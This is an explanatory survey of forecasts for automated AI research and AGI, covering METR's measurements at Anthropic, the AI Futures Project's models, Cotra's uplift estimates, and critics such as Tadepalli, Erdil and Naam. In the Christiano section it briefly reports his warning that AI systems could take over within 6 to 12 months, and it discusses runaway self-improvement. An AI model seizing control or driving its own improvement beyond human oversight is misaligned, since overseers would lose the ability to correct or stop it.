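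Flexible curves can match past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI tested each curve on results that had not been used to fit it. For METR's measure, it first fitted the curves to results from models released up to January 2024 and compared their predictions with the results of later models. It then added one more result, refitted the curves and repeated the comparison. The main score was the average error over the next six months. To see how stable the ranking was, Epoch AI also removed individual results or short blocks of data and checked whether a different curve would rank first.

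Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, the two-line model performed best, and reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as earlier ones. On the fourth, WeirdML, a single straight line performed best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a change.

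This result supports using a doubling time of around four months for the near future, at least for programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. It doesn't show that the doubling time will keep getting shorter. Several upward-bending curves did nearly as well as the two lines, and their forecasts differ enormously when extended for several years.

Kokotajlo suspected the faster trend was temporary. He thought AI companies had sped up progress since 2024 by greatly expanding reinforcement learning, and that they couldn't keep expanding it at the same pace once it took up most of their training computation. In December 2025 he expected a slowdown within a year or two. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November 2026 shows no slowdown yet.

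### The model behind *AI 2027* and its critics

*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which coding agents become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research dramatically, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests reading the scenario as about the 80th percentile for speed.

One of the models behind AI 2027 extended METR's trend in task length until AI became a "superhuman coder", meaning it could do the work of 30 copies of every programmer at a company, each as good as the company's best and working 30 times as fast. With median inputs, the model gave a date of January 2027 if each doubling in task length took less time than the last, and September 2028 if it didn't.

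In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal published a detailed critique of this model. One of titotal's main objections was that neither theory nor past data justified the assumption that each doubling takes less time than the last. Under that assumption, as the table above shows, task length reaches infinity within a fixed time, so the forecast depends very little on how capable AI is today. In reply, Lifland accepted several corrections but still defended the possibility of accelerating growth.

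AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) argues that AI will at some point outperform people on tasks of every length. Its horizon must therefore eventually become infinite, which can't happen if it keeps doubling at a constant rate. This theoretical argument is a good reason to expect acceleration eventually, but it doesn't show that acceleration will begin before AI can automate coding.

Early evidence went against the accelerating version. In *tdko's Shortform* on LessWrong, tdo (2025) noted that GPT-5's time horizon at 80% reliability was only 25 minutes. A commenter replied that the accelerating curve in *AI 2027* required four hours by the end of that year. The AI Futures Project later attributed 0.6 years of its change in forecast to slow progress at 80% reliability, but noted that Claude Opus 4.5 had done well at 50%.

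### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the old model. The new one uses METR's trend to convert the time horizon that the forecaster thinks an Automated Coder would need into an amount of effective compute. It then simulates how soon a leading company will reach that amount. Slower growth in computing power or staff delays the date, while help from AI brings it forward. Later stages simulate how AI learns to choose good research directions and how quickly superintelligence might follow.

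With median inputs, the new model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the accelerating version of the old one. AI Futures Project breaks the difference down roughly as follows:

| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can fully automate coding | 2 years later |
| New estimates of other inputs, mostly about the horizon trend | 1 year later |
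| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year later |
| Research also needs computing power for experiments | 1 year later |

The old model did not account for software improvements getting harder to find. It assumed that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast forever. A programming error also exaggerated how much AI would help before it became a superhuman coder. The authors said that correcting the model had changed their views more than new evidence had.

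The new model's median date for an Automated Coder is late 2030, and its 90th percentile is 2062. Lifland moved his own estimates to mid-2032 and 2085 to allow for further mistakes and possible shortages of training data.

Over the next eight months, both Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their medians earlier:

| Forecaster | Median at the start of 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 | 90th percentile in August |
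|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Lifland | early 2032 | mid-2030 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

According to the AI Futures Project, the April change came mainly from METR's new suite and the strong results of new models. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his new doubling time, that change alone moves his forecast about six months earlier.

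By August the group had become less satisfied with time horizons, since nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. It added two other ways to set the requirement. The group's favourite uses uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the people who use it. An uplift of 1 means no help, so Lifland and colleagues extrapolate the amount above 1. In a simple version with Kokotajlo's estimates, coding uplift is 2 today, the excess doubles every five months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20:

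5 months × log₂[(20 − 1) / (2 − 1)] ≈ 21 months

That gives May 2028. The target matters much less here than it does for time horizons. Raising it from 20 to 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months. Present uplift is harder to establish. An uplift of 1.2 instead of 2 moves the date a year later, and an uplift of 4 moves it eight months earlier. A ten-month doubling time would move the date to early 2030.

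The third method extrapolates revenue. In a simple version from December, the AI Futures Project started with about $20 billion a year for leading AI companies and projected that it would keep growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, about the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The group acknowledged that every earlier fast-growing technology sector had levelled off, and that it is unclear how much revenue would indicate AGI. In August it used the revenue trend to estimate the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder.

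All three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. But the methods share a simulation of computing power, staff and research, so an error in it would affect all three. The group revised its forecasts again in November.

### A simpler model with a shorter tail

Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's original paper, thought the AI Futures Model was too sensitive to one of its 33 parameters, the one that controls whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier or harder. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which he wrote in February 2026, reports that changing this parameter alone can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

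Kwa's own model has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons. Its central variable is f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so research labour becomes 1/(1 − f) times as effective. At 50% automation the factor is 2, and at 99% it is 100. The odds of automation rise with effective compute:

f / (1 − f) = (effective compute / E)^v

E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v controls how quickly greater capability leads to more automation. Going from 50% to 99% of tasks raises the ratio of tasks AI can do to tasks it can't from 1 to 99. With Kwa's range for v, this requires between about 1,000 and 240 million times as much effective compute. He assumes that computing power initially grows 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. At that rate, going from 50% to 99%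 would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years.

In the full model, automation can also speed up software research, while growth in computing power slows after 2029. Its median date for 99% automation of AI research is in 2032. This milestone differs from an Automated Coder or AGI because the remaining 1% of tasks could still require people. Kwa deliberately made several cautious assumptions, including that doublings never speed up and that automation never reaches 100%.

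Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hit a wall or people deliberately slowed it. In his model, a later date required both slow automation and software improvements that quickly became harder to find. He gave each input a triangular distribution, which assigns no probability outside fixed limits, and he based those limits on educated guesses. He couldn't test the model on earlier years because AI had automated very little research before 2025. If a forecaster thinks the true values might lie outside his limits, their forecast should have a longer tail than his model produces, even if they accept its median.

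## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research in 2026

Models like Kwa's and the AI Futures Project's depend on an estimate of how much AI already speeds up the people who build it. Until recently, forecasters mostly guessed this number. In the autumn of 2026, METR measured the pace of progress inside Anthropic, OpenAI published part of its training record, and several forecasters moved their dates for automated AI research into 2027.

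### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use. On 5 November they published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain.

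The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast AECI scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
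| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |

METR gave two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 probably exaggerates the change, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The benchmarks are also close to saturation and consist of tasks with clear answers, so their link to less well-defined work is uncertain.

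METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers told METR of "signs of life". Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

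Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR also wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so the full version might not settle the matter. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. Its judgement deserves more weight than a company's own claim, but less than a result that other researchers can reproduce.

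Anthropic published a more dramatic measure in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development. The company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. A straight line through those two points reaches 50% in February 2027 and 100% a year later. An S-shaped curve through the same points would pass 50% in October 2026, so the forecast depends heavily on the choice of curve. The estimate also relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and AI could lead a large share of the work without leading the most important parts, where METR found it still needed people.

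### Did Anthropic speed up because of AI?

The pace of AI progress had already increased once. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best score on its index to April 2024, around the time companies began using large-scale reinforcement learning to train reasoning models. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out that this acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Each company sped up once, and the industry's best score has not sped up a second time to reach four times its original rate. Anthropic may simply have gained from reasoning models later than OpenAI did.

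This explanation would make a large difference to forecasts, because a new training method can raise the rate of progress once, while AI that speeds up its own development could keep raising it. METR's findings are partly compatible with the first account, since METR also thought non-AI factors had mattered in late 2025. Its 80% figure refers to the acceleration in October 2026, and the reasons for that number are redacted.

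The shape of the AECI graph doesn't settle the question, because the arrival of Mythos, a new and larger family of Anthropic models, could have produced a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought that reading was defensible based on released models alone, but not once METR had added Anthropic's unreleased models. On LessWrong, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that a jump at Mythos also fits well if progress afterwards runs at 1.63 times the earlier rate, which is still an acceleration, but a smaller one.

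### What the loss curves add

Later in November OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same unseen text from OpenAI's codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

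But the old rate may be a poor baseline. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because OpenAI's progress came from later stages of training. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition. If that is the whole explanation, AI assistance did not cause the steep fall in loss, and the fall should end once the backlog is used up. The philosopher Toby Ord has also worried that the graph's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss.

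Anthropic responded with its own curve on 4 December. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports how METR then updated its analysis. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. The change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was flat. That supports gw's explanation for at least some of the difference. For OpenAI, the estimated speed-up ranges from four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

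Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Lorica, in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had similar losses but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index.

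The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026, when OpenAI's loss fell suddenly but neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index showed a matching break in trend. On 5 December, three METR researchers hypothesized that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, so test scores can rise while the loss barely moves, and that the balance between the two has shifted over time. Until someone confirms this, the loss data only weakly support METR's finding about Anthropic, because the two measures give different dates and sizes for the speedup.

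### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must be helping individual researchers by a factor of about ten. Cotra now works at METR but had no part in its Anthropic assessment.

Cotra assumes that capability depends on effective compute, so if training computation keeps growing at the same rate, any acceleration must come from better algorithms. Let c be the yearly growth from computation and s the yearly growth from algorithms, both on a logarithmic scale. For the total growth rate to double, algorithmic growth must rise from s to 2(s + c) − c, which is 2 + c/s times its previous rate. This factor is 3 if the two sources had contributed equally, and 2.5 if algorithms had contributed twice as much as computation. Cotra gives 2.5 to 3, then widens the range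 to 2 to 3 because METR's estimate is uncertain and AI may not explain all of the acceleration.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a standard formula from economics, the Cobb–Douglas function, in which the pace of discovery is proportional to

labour^a × experimental computation^(1−a)

She sets a to one half, so that both inputs matter equally, and assumes that computation for experiments stayed on its earlier trend. Effective labour then has to be multiplied by the square of the desired speed-up, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

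Cotra's final step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. When researchers work through the easy improvements faster, they also reach the hard ones sooner. Hiring used to make up for this, but it has not sped up, so AI has to help more and more to keep progress at its new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months at that pace, the uplift needed today may be around 10, though she says substantially more or less is plausible.

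Her result depends heavily on *a*, for which there is little direct evidence. The table shows the uplift needed before the adjustment for harder ideas.

| Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Labour matters less (a = 0.3) | Equal (a = 0.5) | Labour matters more (a = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 2.5 times | 21 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| 3 times | 39 | 9 | 4.8 |

Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside, with their thinking, reading and meetings all sped up equally. Greenblatt calls this speedup "serial labour acceleration". It is usually worth more than turning each researcher into a team of ten, since ten people rarely do ten times as much useful work as one. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI had produced an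 uplift of even 4 by this definition, and wrote that he would radically shorten his timelines if it had.

Direct evidence about uplift is poor. In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff reported an uplift of about 12, which fits Cotra's figure well. But people seem to overestimate uplift, and they may be thinking of the tasks where AI helped most. In METR's (2026) survey of AI use, published in May, participants reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. In July, Kwa (2026) tried a more objective measure, the amount of code merged. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and he calculated that this implied an uplift of more than 2 if the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues at METR disagreed.

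Cotra claims that the acceleration could compound, because better AI speeds up researchers, who then build better AI sooner. If this continues, she writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

A toy example shows what that claim depends on. Suppose the pace is now twice the old one, and that it doubles again after every D years' worth of progress at the old pace. The next doublings take D/2 years, D/4 years, D/8 years and so on. These times add up to D, so progress would become infinitely fast after D years. But if each doubling needs twice as much progress as the one before, because ideas keep getting harder, every doubling takes D/2 years and progress never becomes infinitely fast. METR's data cover at most one doubling, which is too little to tell these cases apart.

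### The AI Futures Project's November revision

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project published a new forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It starts from METR's two main numbers and estimates that AI alone was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its past rate. This figure is consistent with taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74. The forecast puts this speedup five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*.

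Their own model had implied that this was unlikely. In August, even the version with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. At the time, Kokotajlo's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher was just before 2029. They all now think this milestone will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. METR's report was the largest reason for the change.

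The group supported its new forecast with several quick calculations.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste" (its skill at choosing what to investigate) in a straight line | July or September 2027, depending on the treatment of uncertain inputs |
| Extend the growth in uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
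| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | December 2027, or July 2027 if AI gave no meaningful help a year ago |
| Davidson's toy model, if software improvements alone can sustain an explosion in capabilities | Some time in 2027 |
| August model, filtered to match an acceleration of 1.7 in November | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods use data from Anthropic and more than one uses staff reports of uplift. Some of the simple methods could also give dates that are too late, because they leave out the further acceleration that more automation would bring.

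For the last row, Lifland and colleagues kept only the August model's simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026, and looked at when a Superhuman AI Researcher arrived in them. In the typical simulation they kept, AI already chose research directions as well as the median human researcher by September 2026, so little was left to achieve before that milestone. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 times in May, the dates moved later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the simulations they had first kept.

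Filtering on 1.7 treats METR's estimate as exact, but METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3. Suppose a forecaster had expected AI to speed up progress by about 1.2 times this year, close to Greenblatt's expectation of 1.15 to 1.3, with a 4% chance of 1.7 or more. Treating METR's range as an 80% interval and weighting the old belief and the new measurement by their precision gives a best estimate of about 1.4. A forecaster with little confidence in the old belief should end up closer to 1.7. But a model that assigned the observed value such a low probability may also be wrong about what happens next, and filtering doesn't change the model's structure. The group looked for the cause of its error and reached no firm conclusion.

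### Tadepalli's objections

Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but he changed his mind two weeks later, after the AI Futures Project's revision. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that people are changing their forecasts too quickly.

Tadepalli's most important objection is that METR measured only how much AI was speeding up AI research, not whether automating that research would lead to AI that beats experts at everything. Many people with long timelines already accept that AI research could become largely automated, but think that progress elsewhere will depend on slower things, such as collecting data in other fields. METR's findings give them no reason to change their minds. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but hasn't studied it enough to argue for it.

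Suppose there is a 70% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and, if it arrives, a 70% chance that TED-AI follows before the end of that year. The chance of TED-AI before 2028 is then 49%, near the middle of the AI Futures Project's range. Someone who accepts the first number but puts the second at 20% gets 14%. Even perfect data about Anthropic's speed would not resolve the disagreement over the second number.

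Tadepalli also questions whether AI caused most of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in the computation used for training, but not in the computation used for experiments. Cotra's and Tadepalli's calculations both assume that computation for experiments stayed on trend. Tadepalli thinks this is very unlikely, because a company whose researchers become more productive should want to give them more computing power to test their ideas. In Greenblatt's model, doubling the growth rate of computation for experiments would multiply the overall pace by 1.24 if nothing else changed.

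On a logarithmic scale, a factor of 1.24 is about 31% of a doubling, which would leave less than METR's 80% for AI. Tadepalli goes further and expects that experimental computation contributed about as much as AI did. Two equal contributions of 1.24 would raise the pace only about 1.5 times, so his view would hold only if the acceleration were smaller than METR's central estimate or experimental computation had grown even faster. The split between the two matters for the future because Anthropic cannot keep expanding its experiments above trend for long without taking computing power from something else.

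He also finds the uplift that Cotra needs hard to believe. In his earlier explainer, a sevenfold uplift was enough for an AI-driven acceleration of about 1.6. But he calculates that a company with such an uplift would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental computation, than give up its best AI. He suspects that few researchers at Anthropic would agree to that trade. The 98% figure fits the assumption that making everyone seven times as fast is equivalent to having 49 (7²) times as many people.

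When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. A team that keeps 60% of its people needs to work √(1/0.6), or about 1.3, times as fast to compensate. With an uplift of that size, Greenblatt's model gives an overall acceleration of only 1.10 to 1.12. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be only slightly higher. He suspects that people report large numbers partly because the polls ask for multiples. Someone who says they are 12 times as productive might hesitate to say they are 1,100% more productive.

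This is his strongest evidence, but it measures something different from what Cotra calculated. The OpenAI researchers compared the newest AI with GPT-5.2, which was already a capable model, rather than with no AI. If GPT-5.2 had already made them 1.5 times as fast, their total uplift would be about 2. They also work at OpenAI, not Anthropic. Even so, an uplift of 2 is far below 10. If the true figure is nearer 2, either AI accounts for much less of Anthropic's acceleration than METR guessed or Cotra's formula is wrong.

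Google DeepMind's recovery gives Tadepalli another reason for doubt. He and many others had thought it was falling behind because OpenAI and Anthropic had better internal models to help with research. Its latest Gemini models have since closed much of the gap in publicly released models, although its own results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic. If help from AI were decisive, a company with weaker AI should not have caught up. This argument is suggestive, but a company can also catch up by spending more or adopting methods that others discovered first.

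Finally, Tadepalli finds people's reactions suspiciously asymmetric. By the rule Carlsmith described, anyone who shortened their timeline sharply after METR's report should have been prepared to lengthen it if METR had found no acceleration.

### Christiano and Mowshowitz

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano is among those who expect the fastest change. He presented his forecast in three days of talks and in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano thinks AI is on course for very rapid progress very soon, and that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. He wants companies to pause until alignment and security are much better. His forecast doesn't include a median date for AGI, but his warning of a possible takeover by late 2027 implies that he takes seriously the possibility of extremely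 capable AI by then.

Mowshowitz's position is between those of Tadepalli and the AI Futures Project. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, but not far below. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Unlike Tadepalli, he expects such a system to lead quickly to AI that is better than people at almost everything, because it could build its own successors.

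He thinks his colleagues changed their forecasts in the right direction, but late. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing faster progress for months, and Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times about six weeks before METR's report. The report therefore changed his own forecast only slightly. He also warns against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline, because when growth is exponential, a small error in the rate of acceleration can change the date a lot.

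## Bottlenecks and economic evidence behind multi-decade estimates

People who expect AGI to take decades usually accept that AI is improving quickly, but argue that something slower will hold it back, such as computing power, real-world data or the time businesses need to change. Ege Erdil, who helped devise the time-invariant version of Laplace's rule, made one of the most detailed cases in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025). He gave a median of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work, and about a 30% chance that it would happen within 10 years. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* gives his median as 2045.

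Erdil has since moved to Google DeepMind. In late November 2026, Patel gave Erdil's median for "full automation" as 2040. If the phrase still refers to remote work, his median shifted five years earlier over 19 months, and the remaining wait fell from 20 years to about 13. If it now includes physical work, his estimate has shifted by more than that.

### When the slowest task sets the pace

Two tasks are complements when a project needs both and more of one can't make up for a lack of the other. An AI researcher needs code and experimental results, for example, and extra code doesn't replace a missing result.

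Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes 90 days of that work ten times faster. That part now takes 9 days, but the other 10 days stay as they were. The project takes 19 days, so the total speed-up is 100/19, or 5.3 times. In general,

speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

where p is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how much faster it gets. Even if AI did its 90% instantly, the project would still take 10 days, so the speed-up could never exceed 10. If AI can help with only half of the work, a tenfold gain there speeds up the whole by just 1.8 times.

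This mechanism explains why impressive gains on some tasks have small effects overall, but only a very persistent bottleneck would delay AGI by decades. A field that moved 5.3 times as fast would make 20 years of ordinary progress in less than four years. People can also reorganise a project to need less of the slow work, and AI may learn to do that work too.

The last few tasks, however, greatly affect the date. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, points out that if all the people disappeared from any major sector of the economy, its output would fall to zero. She uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines could just barely keep going alone. Her definition of fully automated AI research is much stricter, requiring that the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and lose less than 25% of its pace. She thinks a different definition can easily double or triple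 the median wait for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years.

Economists measure how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose AI multiplies the research labour at a company by L while computing power for experiments stays fixed. If both inputs have equal weight, the pace of research, relative to today, is

[½L^r + ½]^(1/r), with r = 1 − 1/σ

| Elasticity of substitution | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour |
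|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 (the case Cotra used to estimate uplift) | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.3 | 266 |

If the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers is 0.5, no number of automated researchers could more than double the pace of research, whereas with an elasticity of 2 they could increase it hundreds of times. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their baseline model implied that computing power and researchers were substitutes, but a second model, which allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, implied that they were complements. Nobody yet knows which row of the table is closest to the truth, so forecasters on both sides of the argument are partly guessing.

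### Would self-improving AI run away?

Many forecasts of AGI before 2030 rely on a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own algorithms at an explosive rate without needing many more chips. Erdil doubts this will happen. He thinks a researcher's job is about as hard to automate as other remote work, since real workplaces are messy. He also expects shortages of computing power and data to stop the explosion, partly because many software improvements work only at large scale.

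Kokotajlo replies that fully automated AI research would soon overcome weaknesses such as AI's inefficient use of data. Erdil, by contrast, treats data as an input that the research itself needs.

Erdil called his arguments "not very strong". In 2025 he gave about a 10% chance that, within the next decade, algorithms would improve ten times as fast for at least a few months while the stock of computing power no more than doubled. He now gives a software-only singularity a 10% to 20% chance within three years. The two events aren't defined identically, but the implied chance per year has risen from about 1% to between 3.5% and 7%.

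Ramez Naam, the technology writer who compared METR's time horizons with the companies' internal data, has also tried to measure the strength of the self-improvement loop. He concluded in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

In a simple version of such a loop, each improvement speeds up research enough to produce another improvement r times as large. That one leads to another, r² times as large, and so on. The total is

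1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r)

When r reaches 1, the sum grows without limit. If the feedback loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to reach that point, r is between 0.1 and 0.2, and feedback adds only 11% to 25% to each improvement that people make.

*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises Naam's reasons. OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research. Each gain in capability adds less speed than the last, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and computing power. Naam also saw no sign of acceleration, but METR's report on Anthropic, published less than six weeks later, found a sign of it. His point about diminishing returns has held up better. According to Smith, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of it cost more than the last.

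Naam's estimate also describes the loop as it was in 2026, and r may be growing. If it started at 0.15 and doubled with each generation of models, it would pass 1 after three generations. In a research note on the economics of self-improvement, METR (2026) considered whether progress could be slowed by shortages of data, computing power and experiments, or by AI's skills not transferring beyond research. METR didn't find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. It described its numbers as a very loose first draft. The most uncertain was how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress, which is a major factor in r.

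In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord argues that a feedback loop in AI progress can't produce infinite growth by a finite date unless the time needed for each round of improvement shrinks towards zero. Training and testing a model always takes some time. But if each round took a month and doubled AI's capability, the total gain in a year would be 4,096-fold, so this limit still allows very fast progress. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* makes the more practical objection that friction and duplicated work will increase as companies put more agents on a problem.

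Even if all these objections are right, they don't imply a wait of decades. Naam expects extremely rapid progress by the standards of nearly any other technology. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (first half of 2026), Todd cited Greenblatt's estimate that AI made researchers about 1.6 times as productive, and calculated that this would speed up overall AI progress only about 1.2 times. Yet Todd thought existing trends would probably still lead to something like AGI in three to four years without any acceleration. A forecaster who rules out an explosion should take some probability away from 2027 and 2028, but moving it to the 2040s requires a further argument that ordinary progress will slow down.

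### Erdil's argument from revenue

Erdil estimated the time to AGI by extrapolating revenue. Labour receives about 60% of US national income, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, so those jobs pay $7.4 trillion a year. He scaled this up to about $30 trillion for the world, then reduced it to $20 trillion because poorer countries have fewer such jobs. He then asked when NVIDIA, which sells most AI chips, would reach that revenue.

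If NVIDIA's revenue kept growing exponentially at its average rate, it would take seven or eight years. But since early 2023 its annualized revenue had risen by a steady $20 billion each quarter, and at that pace it would take centuries. Erdil preferred a curve between the two, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% with every doubling. He had a good precedent in internet companies, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but, after inflation, has doubled at most twice since 2000.

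NVIDIA's revenue was running at about $160 billion a year when Erdil wrote, so it would have to double seven times to reach $20 trillion. The table shows how long the seven doublings would take if the first took one year.

| Fall in the growth rate with each doubling | Time for seven doublings |
|---|---|
| None | 7 years |
| 10% | 10 years |
| 20% | 15 years |
| 30% | 26 years |
| 50% | 127 years |

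Erdil wrote that the exact figure of 30% wasn't essential, because any slowdown would lead to multi-decade timelines. The table doesn't support this, since a mild slowdown adds only a few years.

So far, revenue growth at the companies building the most advanced models has sped up. According to Todd, their combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. Much of the increase came from Anthropic, which was partly catching up with OpenAI, and Todd doubted that this pace could continue. Still, the figures count against the view that growth had begun to level off in 2025.

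Erdil also calculates how much computation it will take to run trained AI. He starts from Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines have the most trouble matching people at tasks human brains evolved to do well. He writes that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than 10 times faster at tasks such as online research. He expects this advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on harder work, so automating all remote work will at first take at least as much computation as the brains of the people who do it now.

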